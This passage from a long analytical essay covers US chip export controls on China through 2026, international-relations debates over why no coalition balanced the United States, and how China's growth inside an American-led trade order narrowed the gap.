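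Nvidia soon sold China versions of its chips that fell just below the limit, with slower connections between chips. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau based the limit instead on "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to pass the new test. The bureau tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment again in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips nearly everywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

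The controls then became part of trade negotiations. In November 2025, during a truce in the tariff war, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip, with the US government taking 25 percent of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) described the H200 as about 18 months behind the company's best chip. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the change on 15 January. Sellers had to show, among other things, that American buyers would not face shortages, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold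 for use in the United States.

### What China received

Washington approved many chip sales to China, but few chips had been exported by July 2026. A committee of the House of Representatives disclosed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). But in May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that Nvidia had delivered none, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

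By then China had its own licensing system for imports. In August it let in about 10,000 H200s each for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips Washington had licensed for the two companies had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion even at a low price of $20,000 each. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or the estimate is too high.

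On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. It gave no reason, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before in a scandal involving a customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. The customer denies wrongdoing, and Huang has since returned. Nvidia's newer chips remained banned throughout.

The day before that announcement, the bureau had released a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia, which the earlier controls allowed. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H200s, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or drop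 those customers. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, which came out just as Trump was leaving for a meeting with President Xi Jinping. At the end of 2026 the controls were tighter than a year earlier, though Trump could loosen them again. Some members of Congress want to prevent that by putting the controls into law.

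### How far the controls slowed China

The strongest evidence that the controls had some effect is the effort Chinese companies put into getting round them. Rented foreign chips supplied an estimated 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. That share also shows how much the controls failed to block. The November rule could remove up to a quarter of China's AI computing power if officials enforce it strictly, but it exempts chips that serve social media and other commercial purposes. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

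Smuggling was another way around the export controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect, and does not show how many of these chips reached China or whether the developers rented them abroad instead. Huang conceded to Congress in December 2026 that some chips had ended up in China.

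China's own production has grown, but it cannot yet replace what the controls keep out. In August 2026 James reported that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market, but cited leaked, unconfirmed remarks from the AI company DeepSeek about a shortage of chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) quotes an analyst who names the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck, even though it appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with every reason to play the problem down. The newspaper also reports that China's largest chipmaker increased its capacity by about 10 percent in a year, but that figure includes ordinary chips, which the controls were never meant to stop. The controls have probably slowed China most in making the best chips and building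 large clusters of them, and much less in running existing AI models.

Huang, whose company wants the Chinese market, argues that bans make the problem worse by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. In remarks to Congress reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he said that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. He has a point, because Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have less reason to buy Huawei's. But chip sales can keep China dependent on American technology only if China agrees to buy, and Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, to support its domestic suppliers.

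## Why other states did not unite against the United States, and why it did not try to rule them

Beijing's effort to do without American chips is a late and fairly mild case of what many scholars had expected from every large country in the 1990s. According to balance-of-power theory, states have no government above them to protect them, so when one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, the others build up their own arms or join alliances until its lead is gone. In 1993 Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne separately applied this reasoning to the United States and predicted that new great powers would soon rise to offset it.

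Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, gave two reasons why unipolarity should be the least durable distribution of power. A dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself in the long run. Even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it may do later. History seemed to support him, since the two coalitions that defeated Napoleon and the two that won the world wars all fell apart after their victories. He was not troubled that a new balance was slow to form, because earlier great wars had left several great powers standing, while the Cold War had left only one.

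He expected the new balance to come from Asia. China's economy was growing by 7 to 9 percent a year, fast enough to double every eight to ten years, and he thought China would become a great power "even without trying very hard". Japan would follow, with nuclear weapons of its own, as its memories of the Second World War faded. He expected little from the European Union, which could act abroad only when all its members agreed.

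Waltz admitted that he could say a balance would return but not when, which makes his prediction almost impossible to refute. *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (Layne, 1997) was more specific, giving American predominance "perhaps another decade". By 2006 Layne had conceded that the predictions of 1993 were wrong, though he still believed in the reasoning behind them and pointed to China's rise. He explained the error partly by arguing that the second-rank powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. He also thought it harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than to stop one from becoming dominant.

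### Wohlforth's reply

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was an America that stopped taking part in world affairs. He developed the case with Brooks in 2002. It has four steps:

1. The gap is too large. Once the strongest state's share of world power passes a certain threshold, opposing it costs more than other states are willing to pay.
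2. The leader is far away. Oceans protect the United States and also make it less frightening. Napoleon's France and the Soviet Union sat in the middle of other powers and specialised in seizing territory.
3. The possible rivals are close to one another. If China, Russia, Japan or Germany armed heavily enough to match the United States, it would become an immediate threat to its neighbours, and they would react first.
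4. A coalition is a poor substitute for a single state. Its members would have to pool their forces under separate governments, and several of them would have to give up a profitable alliance with Washington while Washington looked on.

In 2006 the United States accounted for 46 percent of world military spending. To match that, a coalition would have needed 85 percent of all other countries' combined spending, and it would have fallen short if Britain and one or two other American allies had stayed out.

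Budgets alone, however, do not show whether a coalition could have balanced the United States. Paul objected that in the nuclear age a coalition needs only a rough equilibrium, and he saw no clear reason why Russia and China together could not achieve one. But he also doubted Waltz's prediction that the United States would exhaust itself. Most past great powers, among them Spain, Austria-Hungary and Japan, declined after long wars with other empires, and no such war was expected.

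The argument about distance has held up well. *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion* (2022) describes two advantages of an island-like power. Such a power faces few threats at home, so it can send more of its strength abroad, and other states find it an attractive protector because it is poorly placed to conquer them.

Waltz and Wohlforth agreed that China and Japan would react to each other. Waltz thought the rivalry would raise both countries to great-power rank and so help end unipolarity, while Wohlforth thought it would keep them occupied with each other. Japan's behaviour fits Wohlforth's view better, since it tied itself more closely to the United States in a defence agreement in 1997 and has never built a nuclear weapon. Waltz was closer to right about China, which has grown strong despite its neighbours.

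### Power or threat

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, argued instead that states balance against threats. A state's power is only one part of the threat it poses, along with its distance, the forces it has for attack, and what others believe it intends. This explains why Western Europe and Japan spent the Cold War allied with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union, which was nearer and had troops in the middle of Germany.

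Walt and Wohlforth both expected little balancing against the United States in the 1990s, but for different reasons. If Wohlforth is right, the United States could behave badly and still face no serious coalition, because other states would still have too much to lose by joining one. Walt's view implies that a more aggressive United States would meet more resistance.

Paul's explanation is close to Walt's. He thinks states form military alliances against a leader only if they fear losing their independence, and none of the major powers feared this from the United States. Some had nuclear weapons, and they also counted on American voters and institutions to restrain the United States. Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, add that American strategy after September 2001 threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups. Most other countries either shared American aims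 or had no direct stake.

### What the other powers did

The major powers' falling military budgets in the late 1990s are the clearest evidence against the prediction of 1993. American spending kept rising, and by 2003–04 the United States paid for about 60 percent of the world's military research, according to Paul. He found that China, France, Germany, India and Russia did not significantly increase their spending in response. That is less true of China, whose budget was growing steadily, as Waltz had noted, although from a low base and partly because of Taiwan.

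The alliances are even harder for Waltz to explain. *Who's Afraid of Mr. Big?*, an essay in the American foreign policy magazine The National Interest, points out that the coalition against revolutionary France had essentially ended by 1822. But the American alliances outlived the Soviet Union, and NATO took in new members.

Russia, China, India and several European countries announced partnerships in these years, but Brooks and Wohlforth found that these had little substance. Russia and China distrusted each other, traded little and depended on the West for capital and technology. After the attacks of September 2001, President Vladimir Putin quickly sought closer ties with Washington, and Russia's partnership with Beijing did not slow him.

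This record does not show whether Wohlforth or Walt is right, because until 2002 the United States had threatened few governments that mattered to the other great powers. The Iraq war is a better test because American power was much the same in 2003 as in 2001, but many governments found American behaviour more alarming.

### The Security Council in 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and weapons inspectors returned to the country. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war. They needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. France and Russia, which could veto the draft, opposed it, as did Germany, which held a temporary seat. The sponsors withdrew it on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

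Supporters of the "soft balancing" thesis saw Iraq as only the occasion for resisting American power. The German commentator Josef Joffe wrote that the three governments had acted "to contain and constrain American power". In *America as European Hegemon*, published in The National Interest the same year, Layne argued that France, Germany, Russia and China were developing new habits of cooperation against Washington. Pape thought these habits could become the basis for real military balancing if President Bush continued to act alone, and he advised the United States to give up preventive war as a regular policy.

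Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, replied that governments obstruct one another all the time. During the 1960s France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury to undermine the monetary system, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Nobody mistook France for a geopolitical rival, because everyone could compare its behaviour with the Soviet Union's. They argued that an action counts as balancing only if the government would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They tested this explanation against four other motives: economic interest, security in the government's own region, disagreement about the policy itself, and domestic politics. In four cases, including the Iraq dispute, they found no support for soft balancing.

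Domestic politics explains much of the German position. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had campaigned against a war in Iraq in the summer of 2002 and narrowly won re-election that September. Russia had oil contracts with Saddam Hussein's government, which also owed it billions of dollars. France's motives are less clear. President Jacques Chirac spoke openly of wanting a multipolar world, but he also thought that the inspections were working and that a war would make terrorism worse.

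The three governments' later actions are better evidence than their motives. In May 2003, two months after the invasion, all three voted for a resolution that recognised the United States and Britain as the occupying powers in Iraq and lifted sanctions. France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009. Neither France nor Germany built up forces to oppose the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore seem to have been right about the two European allies. The opposition did cost the United States money, though. Other governments had paid much of the cost of the 1991 war, but the United States had to pay for most of the 2003 war itself.

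Soft balancing may work better when weak states use it slowly. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes Latin American opposition to American interventions between 1898 and 1936 as soft balancing. At inter-American conferences in 1933 and 1936, the United States accepted a rule against intervening in its neighbours' affairs. It later broke the rule, but for a time these countries had changed American policy without the military strength to resist the United States.

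### Institutions and the appearance of a concert

Other scholars put more weight on how Washington used its power. In *America Unrivaled* (2002), which collects competing explanations by Waltz and others, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry describes the American order as a bargain. A state that has just won a great war can take what it likes, but it must then keep enforcing the result, and its advantage will shrink with time. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The leader therefore agrees to act through institutions such as NATO that limit how it uses its power, and the others accept its leadership in return. They trust this commitment partly because the United States is an open democracy, where foreign governments can watch decisions take shape and lobby against them. Leaving also becomes harder once armies and ministries have organised their work around the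 institutions.

Waltz thought this reversed cause and effect. In his view, strong states make the rules and break them when they choose, and institutions fail when they no longer match the distribution of power. The wars in Kosovo and Iraq support his point about breaking rules. But the allies stayed in NATO after both wars, as Ikenberry would expect if the institutions had become too valuable to leave. Wohlforth would also expect them to stay, because they had nowhere better to go, so their staying cannot settle the dispute.

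The Australian scholar Coral Bell recommended a similar policy for less idealistic reasons. In *American Ascendancy*, published in The National Interest in 1999, she advised Washington to run the unipolar world as if it were a concert of powers, like the one through which the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe consulted one another. American officials would keep seeking resolutions and consensus, even where they could act without them. This took diplomatic work, but it eased consciences and protected allied leaders from their critics at home. She also advised Washington to bring Russia in, as the victors over Napoleon had admitted France three years after defeating it.

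Bell thought that President Clinton was already running the unipolar world as if it were a concert of powers, and that unipolarity could last at least another forty years. She called the concert a pretence. In the Kosovo war, for example, American aircraft flew more than 70 percent of the missions, and Russia's and China's power of veto in the Security Council did not stop them. Both countries accepted the outcome because Russia needed Western aid and China needed the American market. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it dropped the pretence, and its allies objected far more loudly.

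### Limits at home

American voters and politicians also restrained the United States. After American soldiers were killed in Mogadishu in 1993, Congress cut off funding for combat operations in Somalia after March 1994. In April 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, a motion to support the air campaign failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie. The same day, the House voted 249 to 180 to bar spending on ground troops unless Congress approved them first.

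Domestic politics sometimes pushed the United States to intervene abroad. Waltz argued that it acted in Bosnia only when Senator Robert Dole moved to make the war there an issue in the coming presidential election. But presidents got little political reward for long foreign projects. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 and lost the 1992 election, which was largely about the economy. A president can normally serve no more than eight years, so a plan to hold a lead for thirty years needs the agreement of at least four presidents. Bush, Clinton and the younger Bush agreed on keeping the lead, but they differed over how much to spend and how far to consult allies.

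### Could not, or did not try

A leading state may fail to gain lasting control because other states defeat its attempt, or because it never tries. The American record includes both kinds of failure, depending on how one defines control.

The United States did try to preserve its lead, as its 1992 planning guidance and later strategies show. It also tried to change the behaviour of particular governments, but failed. By 2006 it had not persuaded or forced North Korea or Iran to stop their nuclear programmes.

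There is much less evidence that the United States tried to rule other states. Even the 1992 draft, which was not expected to become public, proposed winning over the rich allies rather than governing them. The United States also spent far less on its military than a government trying and failing to control the world would have. According to Bell, the Soviet Union put as much as 20 percent of its national product into competing with the United States, nearly six times the share that the United States spent on its military in 2002.

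Governments may also give up an aim because they expect to fail, and then the two explanations are hard to separate. In 1991, for example, the United States decided against trying to occupy Iraq partly because it feared losing its Arab allies. The best evidence in such cases is what officials said to one another before they had weighed the drawbacks.

The other great powers' passivity after 1991 is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to an American attempt to rule them. Napoleon and Hitler tried to rule the other powers of their time, and coalitions defeated them. But both had armies on their neighbours' borders, so their defeats do not show whether an equally ambitious state an ocean away would meet the same resistance.

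## How China caught up inside an American-led economy

Although no coalition formed against the United States, its lead shrank, mostly because China grew. China's economy was about a sixteenth the size of America's in 1991 and more than three quarters the size thirty years later. Much of this growth came from selling goods to the United States and its allies, under trade rules that Washington had largely designed.

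### How a poor country grows faster than a rich one

A rich country that already uses the best available technology can raise output per person only as fast as somebody invents something better, which for the United States has meant growth of roughly 2 percent a year. A poor country can grow faster for a while by three other means, and economists call the result *catch-up growth*:

1. It copies technology that already exists. This *diffusion*, the spread of technology from the country that developed it to others, costs much less than inventing the technology again.
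2. It moves workers from farms, where each one produces little, to factories, where the same person produces several times as much.
3. It saves and invests heavily. The first good road or power station in a province adds far more to output than the tenth.

The second source, moving workers from farms to factories, requires no new knowledge. Suppose a factory worker produces five times as much as a farm worker, and 60 percent of the workforce farms. If a farm worker's output is 1, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. When one worker in every hundred moves to a factory, the average rises to 2.64, or by 1.5 percent. About 60 percent of Chinese workers farmed in 1991 and about 23 percent in 2023, so on average more than one worker in a hundred left farming each year. China also invested more than 40 percent of its output in most years after 2003, about twice the American share.

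A follower's growth advantage shrinks as it catches up. It grows at roughly g + b(1 − r), where g is the leader's growth rate, b is the speed at which the follower absorbs what the leader already has, and r is the follower's output per person as a fraction of the leader's. Statistics Times (2025), a website that republishes World Bank figures, puts Chinese output per person at purchasing power parity at 4.5 percent of the American level in 1991 and 32 percent in 2024. If g is 2 percent and b is 8 percent, which roughly fits China's early years, the formula gives growth of about 9.6 percent in 1991 and 7.5 percent in 2024. China actually grew by 5 percent in 2024. The formula leaves out diminishing returns to investment and a declining workforce, which the World Bank names among the limits on Chinese growth.

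Most poor countries have had the chance to copy foreign technology, but few have grown as China has. It began with a literate workforce, and its leaders started to allow markets and foreign business in the late 1970s, more than twenty years before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO).

### What the American-led economy supplied

China's factories could take in tens of millions of farm workers only by selling abroad, because Chinese households were too poor to buy most of the output. Chinese goods already entered the United States at the low tariffs that most countries paid, but the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could overturn his decision. The House voted three times in the early 1990s to overturn it. If Congress had done so, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from about 4 percent to about 37 percent. A company thinking of moving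 production to China therefore risked losing its American market a year later.

In October 2000 President Clinton signed a law that gave China permanent normal trade relations, to take effect when it joined the WTO. The law did not cut tariffs, but it removed the threat that they would rise. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2016 that removing this threat had a large effect, and that American manufacturing employment fell most in the industries where tariffs could have risen furthest.

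China joined the WTO in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation. It cut tariffs and opened some industries to foreign companies, and in return the other members had to apply common rules to its goods and take complaints to a tribunal. Chinese exports grew from $266 billion in 2001 to $1.4 trillion in 2008.

China saved enough to pay for most of its own investment, so it gained more from foreign companies' machinery, managers and customers than from their money. In the mid-2000s, firms with foreign owners made more than half of China's exports. The government also made foreign companies share technology in return for access to the Chinese market. A foreign carmaker could build cars in China only through a joint venture in which a Chinese company held at least half, so Volkswagen and General Motors trained the engineers of firms that later competed with them. From 2004 China bought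 high-speed trains from Japanese and European manufacturers on condition that they license the technology and build most of the trains in China. Chinese companies now make their own high-speed trains, which run on the world's longest high-speed network.

Universities also helped China catch up. About 54,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 1999–2000, and about 372,000 twenty years later. Many stayed, but the Chinese government counted more than four million graduates who had returned from all foreign countries by 2019.

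Some of the technology was stolen. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in California to helping hackers in China steal data on American military aircraft, including the C-17 transport. Two years later an American jury convicted Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, of stealing its American supplier's control software. Nobody has a good measure of what theft added, partly because many victims never find out. Theft probably helped China's armed forces and a few advanced industries a great deal, but clothing, furniture and steel, which employed far more of the former farmers, used technology that anyone could buy.

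### The size of the gap

This table gives China's output as a percentage of America's. The figures up to 2021 come from Statistics Times. For 2025, China's output is about $19.5 trillion, based on the $13,862 a head in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China* and a population of about 1.4 billion. American output is $30.8 trillion, according to Trading Economics' *United States*. The purchasing-power figure for 2025 comes from CEPR (2026), a left-leaning think tank in Washington.

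| Year | At market exchange rates | At purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| 2001 | 12.8 | 39.2 |
| 2011 | 49.2 | 90.2 |
| 2021 | 76.9 | 124.3 |
| 2025 | about 63 | about 134 |

To get a yearly closing rate, divide the later percentage by the earlier one, take the nth root for a period of n years, and subtract 1:

1. At market rates the ratio rose 12.3-fold between 1991 and 2021. The thirtieth root of 12.3 is 1.087, so China gained 8.7 percent a year on the United States.
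2. At that rate the ratio doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.087 = 8.3 years.
3. At purchasing power parity the ratio rose 6-fold, which makes 6.2 percent a year and a doubling time of 11.6 years.

The difference between the two rates, about two and a half points a year, came from Chinese prices rising faster than American prices and the yuan rising against the dollar. That part of the gain reversed after 2021, as American consumer prices rose by about 15 percent in three years, Chinese prices hardly moved, and the yuan lost about a tenth of its value in dollars. China's real output still grew faster than America's, so its lead at purchasing power parity widened even as it fell further behind at market rates. If the market-rate trend had continued after 2021, the two economies would have been equal in size by early 2025.

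The peak also varies slightly with the release of the World Bank's data. It is 78 percent in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for China* and *Gross Domestic Product for United States*, which use lower American figures for recent years.

Economists disagree about whether GDP at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity better measures a country's power. CEPR prefers purchasing power parity because exchange rates can move by 10 percent in a year when output has hardly changed. *Unpacking China's GDP*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, calls market rates the most useful for comparing international economic power. Market rates are the right measure of what China buys abroad, but China builds its warships at home and pays for them in yuan, so market rates understate how many it can afford.

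The American share of the world economy fell much less than the American lead over China, now the second-largest economy. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so the United States produced 26 percent of it, down from 29.5 percent in 1999. China's share rose from 3.4 to about 16.5 percent over the same period, while Japan's fell from 14 percent to under 4. Most of the share China gained was lost by America's allies.

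### From output to military power

China turned its wealth into military power slowly. In 2000 it spent about 7 percent as much on its armed forces as the United States did, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2024 it spent about $314 billion, or 31 percent of the American $997 billion. China's output had reached 31 percent of America's at market rates by 2008, about sixteen years before its military spending did. The main reason for the lag is that China spends about 1.7 percent of its output on its forces, while the United States spends about 3.4 percent. China could double its military budget without spending a larger share of its output than the United States does.

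Chinese manufacturing grew much sooner. China made about 6 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value in 2000, passed the United States around 2010, and made about 28 percent in 2023, against 17 percent for the United States. CSIS reports that industry, including mining and construction, accounted for nearly 37 percent of Chinese output in 2024 and 17.3 percent of American output. China's industrial sector is therefore more than a third larger than America's, even at market exchange rates. Chinese yards now build more than half of the world's commercial shipping by tonnage, compared with about 0.1 percent for American yards.

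Those yards also build warships. The Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy in 2024, compared with just under 300 in the American one. Most of the Chinese ships are smaller, and the American fleet displaces roughly twice as much water. China put its third aircraft carrier into service in November 2025, while the United States has eleven, all nuclear-powered.

In 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two carrier groups there, and China had no good way to threaten them. By about 2010 it had fielded the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships some 1,500 kilometres away. It later added the DF-26, which can reach the American base on Guam. Until 2019 a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having any land-based missiles with these ranges. Nobody has tried such a missile against a moving, defended warship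 in battle, but American admirals now have to plan as though it works. The "contested zone" that Posen described off the Chinese coast was several hundred kilometres deep in 2003 and is now several times deeper. China has also enlarged its nuclear forces, but its armed forces have not fought a war since 1979.

China overtook the United States in the number of scientific papers around 2016. Japan's national institute for science policy reported in 2022 that China also produced more of the most-cited 1 percent of papers, with 27 percent against America's 25 percent. Chinese scientists cite one another heavily, which inflates China's share somewhat. By 2023 China's spending on research and development had reached 96 percent of America's at purchasing power parity, according to the OECD.

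### Why Washington helped

American companies wanted Chinese customers and cheap Chinese labour, and they lobbied hard for the 2000 trade law. It passed the House by 237 votes to 197, with 164 Republicans and 73 Democrats in favour. Shoppers got cheaper clothes, toys and electronics, though no organised group represented them.

Officials made the political argument that a richer, better-connected China would have to liberalise, and that a liberal China would have no reason to fight. In 1992, Clinton said that "the cynical calculus of pure power politics simply does not compute" in a world where freedom was advancing, as quoted in Krepon's *Mearsheimer on Great Power Politics*. In March 2000, while asking Congress for the trade law, he compared Beijing's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

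John Mearsheimer, a University of Chicago political scientist, is a leading critic of the policy, but he accepts that American officials believed in it. In a discussion published by Global Times, he said they expected China to become a liberal democracy and a "responsible stakeholder" in an American-led order. But Clinton was also trying to persuade Congress to pass a bill, and the commercial reasons would probably have been enough to pass it.

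Ikenberry (2008) made a more careful version of the argument that did not depend on China becoming a democracy. In *The Rise of China and the Future of the West*, he wrote that China's rise would inevitably end the unipolar moment, but that the order the United States had built could outlast American dominance if Washington strengthened it in time. China would have less reason to overthrow that order, he argued, because it could prosper inside it.

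Beijing proved able to control the internet, and in 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms. Ikenberry's prediction has held up better, because China has stayed in the WTO and the United Nations and uses both. But it has also built islands with military runways in the South China Sea and rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims there.

### The China shock

In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published the standard method for estimating how Chinese imports affected American workers. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared places that made the same things as China, such as furniture, with places that did not. Imports can also rise because American demand rises or American firms fail for other reasons, so they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that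 came from China's growth. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

Three years later Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. About a million of those jobs were in manufacturing, and the rest were in firms that supplied the factories or served their workers. The United States lost nearly 6 million manufacturing jobs over the period, so on this estimate Chinese imports account for about a sixth of that loss, and recession and automation account for much of the rest.

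The job losses came to less than 2 percent of American employment, but they were concentrated in particular towns. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that employment and incomes in those places were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off. Economists had expected workers to move or find other jobs within a few years.

Comparisons between places cannot measure gains that reach the whole country, such as lower prices. In 2018 Robert Feenstra and Akira Sasahara instead traced demand through the links between industries. They estimated that Chinese imports eliminated about 2 million jobs between 1995 and 2011, close to the other estimate, but that growth in American exports to all countries supported 6.6 million. The export jobs were mostly in services and seldom in the towns that had lost furniture factories.

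These towns helped to end the policy. Places more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans, and Autor and his colleagues calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese import penetration had grown half as much. The calculation holds everything else constant, including the candidates and their platforms, and the three states were so close that many other things could also have changed the result. Donald Trump won after campaigning against trade with China, and from 2018 he put tariffs on most Chinese goods, which President Biden kept.

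### Whether Washington could have prevented it

The engagement policy had lost much of its support by then. Early in 2018 two former Obama administration officials, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington had overrated its power to shape China. The journal published replies from American and Chinese writers in *Did America Get China Wrong?* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2018). In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) wrote that engagement may have been "the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history".

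His argument starts from China's population, which was nearly five times that of the United States. Military power depends on population and wealth, so a rich China was bound to be very strong. Strong states try to dominate their own region and to stop others from dominating theirs, so a rich China would challenge the United States in Asia whatever its form of government. American leaders could have seen this in the 1990s and refused China permanent trade relations, kept it out of the WTO and restricted its access to advanced technology. He claims that these steps would have slowed and limited China's rise, not that they would have stopped it.

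Mearsheimer (2004) warned in *Better to Be Godzilla than Bambi* that continued Chinese growth would lead to an intense security competition. He also predicted that India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Russia and Vietnam would probably join the United States to contain China. Japan and India have moved closer to Washington, but Russia has moved closer to Beijing.

That mistake matters because containment would have needed partners. Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues (2022) replied to Mearsheimer in *Foreign Affairs*. Ikenberry conceded there that the liberal bet on China had not worked out, but denied that containment would have been the better policy. *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022), published by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, argues that stifling China's rise was never an option and that believing a clash is unavoidable could make the rivalry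 more dangerous.

Some evidence from the 1990s suggests that under an American embargo, American companies would have lost their Chinese business, much of it to Germany and Japan. Japan resumed lending to China in 1990, the year after the Tiananmen killings. In 1996, when China was angry with the United States over Taiwan and trade, it gave a $1.5 billion aircraft order to the European company Airbus instead of Boeing, and its premier praised Europeans for attaching fewer political conditions. No ally then considered China enough of a threat to give up such orders.

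A rough calculation can estimate how much the United States could have slowed China by itself. In the 1990s, when China was outside the WTO and the United States renewed the tariff rates on Chinese goods each year, China gained 6.6 percent a year on the United States at purchasing power parity. In the following decade it gained 8.7 percent a year. If WTO entry and the trade law caused the whole acceleration, China would have reached its 2011 position relative to the United States about three years later without them. That assumption is generous to Mearsheimer, since China was also building roads and housing rapidly.

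Tougher containment, with high tariffs and allied support, could have done more. If it had halved the rate at which China gained on America from 2001 onwards, Chinese output would have been about 70 percent of America's in 2021 instead of 124 percent. That is the best case for Mearsheimer's policy. But to hold China's output today at half of America's, Washington would have had to keep the average Chinese person slightly poorer than the average Indian is now. It could hardly have done that to a country with a high savings rate, a literate workforce and other export markets.

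China would also have known what the United States was doing, and might have responded by arming earlier, selling more missiles abroad or refusing to vote for sanctions on North Korea. Mearsheimer is probably right that Washington gave China better terms than it had to, especially in letting companies trade advanced technology for market access. But calling this the worst blunder in recent history assumes that the United States controlled far more of China's growth than it did. The chip export controls since 2022 show what denial can do in an industry that depends on a few foreign suppliers, but the industries that were making China richer in 2001 had no such dependence.

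### Is China as strong as it looks?

Beckley contends that all of this overstates what China can do, partly because its large population uses up much of what it produces. In his book *Unrivaled* (2018) he also argued that China gets less output than the United States from each unit of labour and capital, carries heavy debts, and has to guard land borders with fourteen countries while many of its neighbours distrust it. In 2022 he and Hal Brands argued that Chinese power was near its peak.

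China's record since then supports part of this. Its population began to fall in 2022. The property market, where households had put most of their savings, went into a long slump after the developer Evergrande ran out of money in 2021. The World Bank's *Rebalancing Growth* (2026) projects growth of 4.4 percent for 2026, with weak consumption but strong exports and high-tech investment. Official figures may overstate growth because, as CSIS notes, Chinese officials have often inflated economic data for political reasons.

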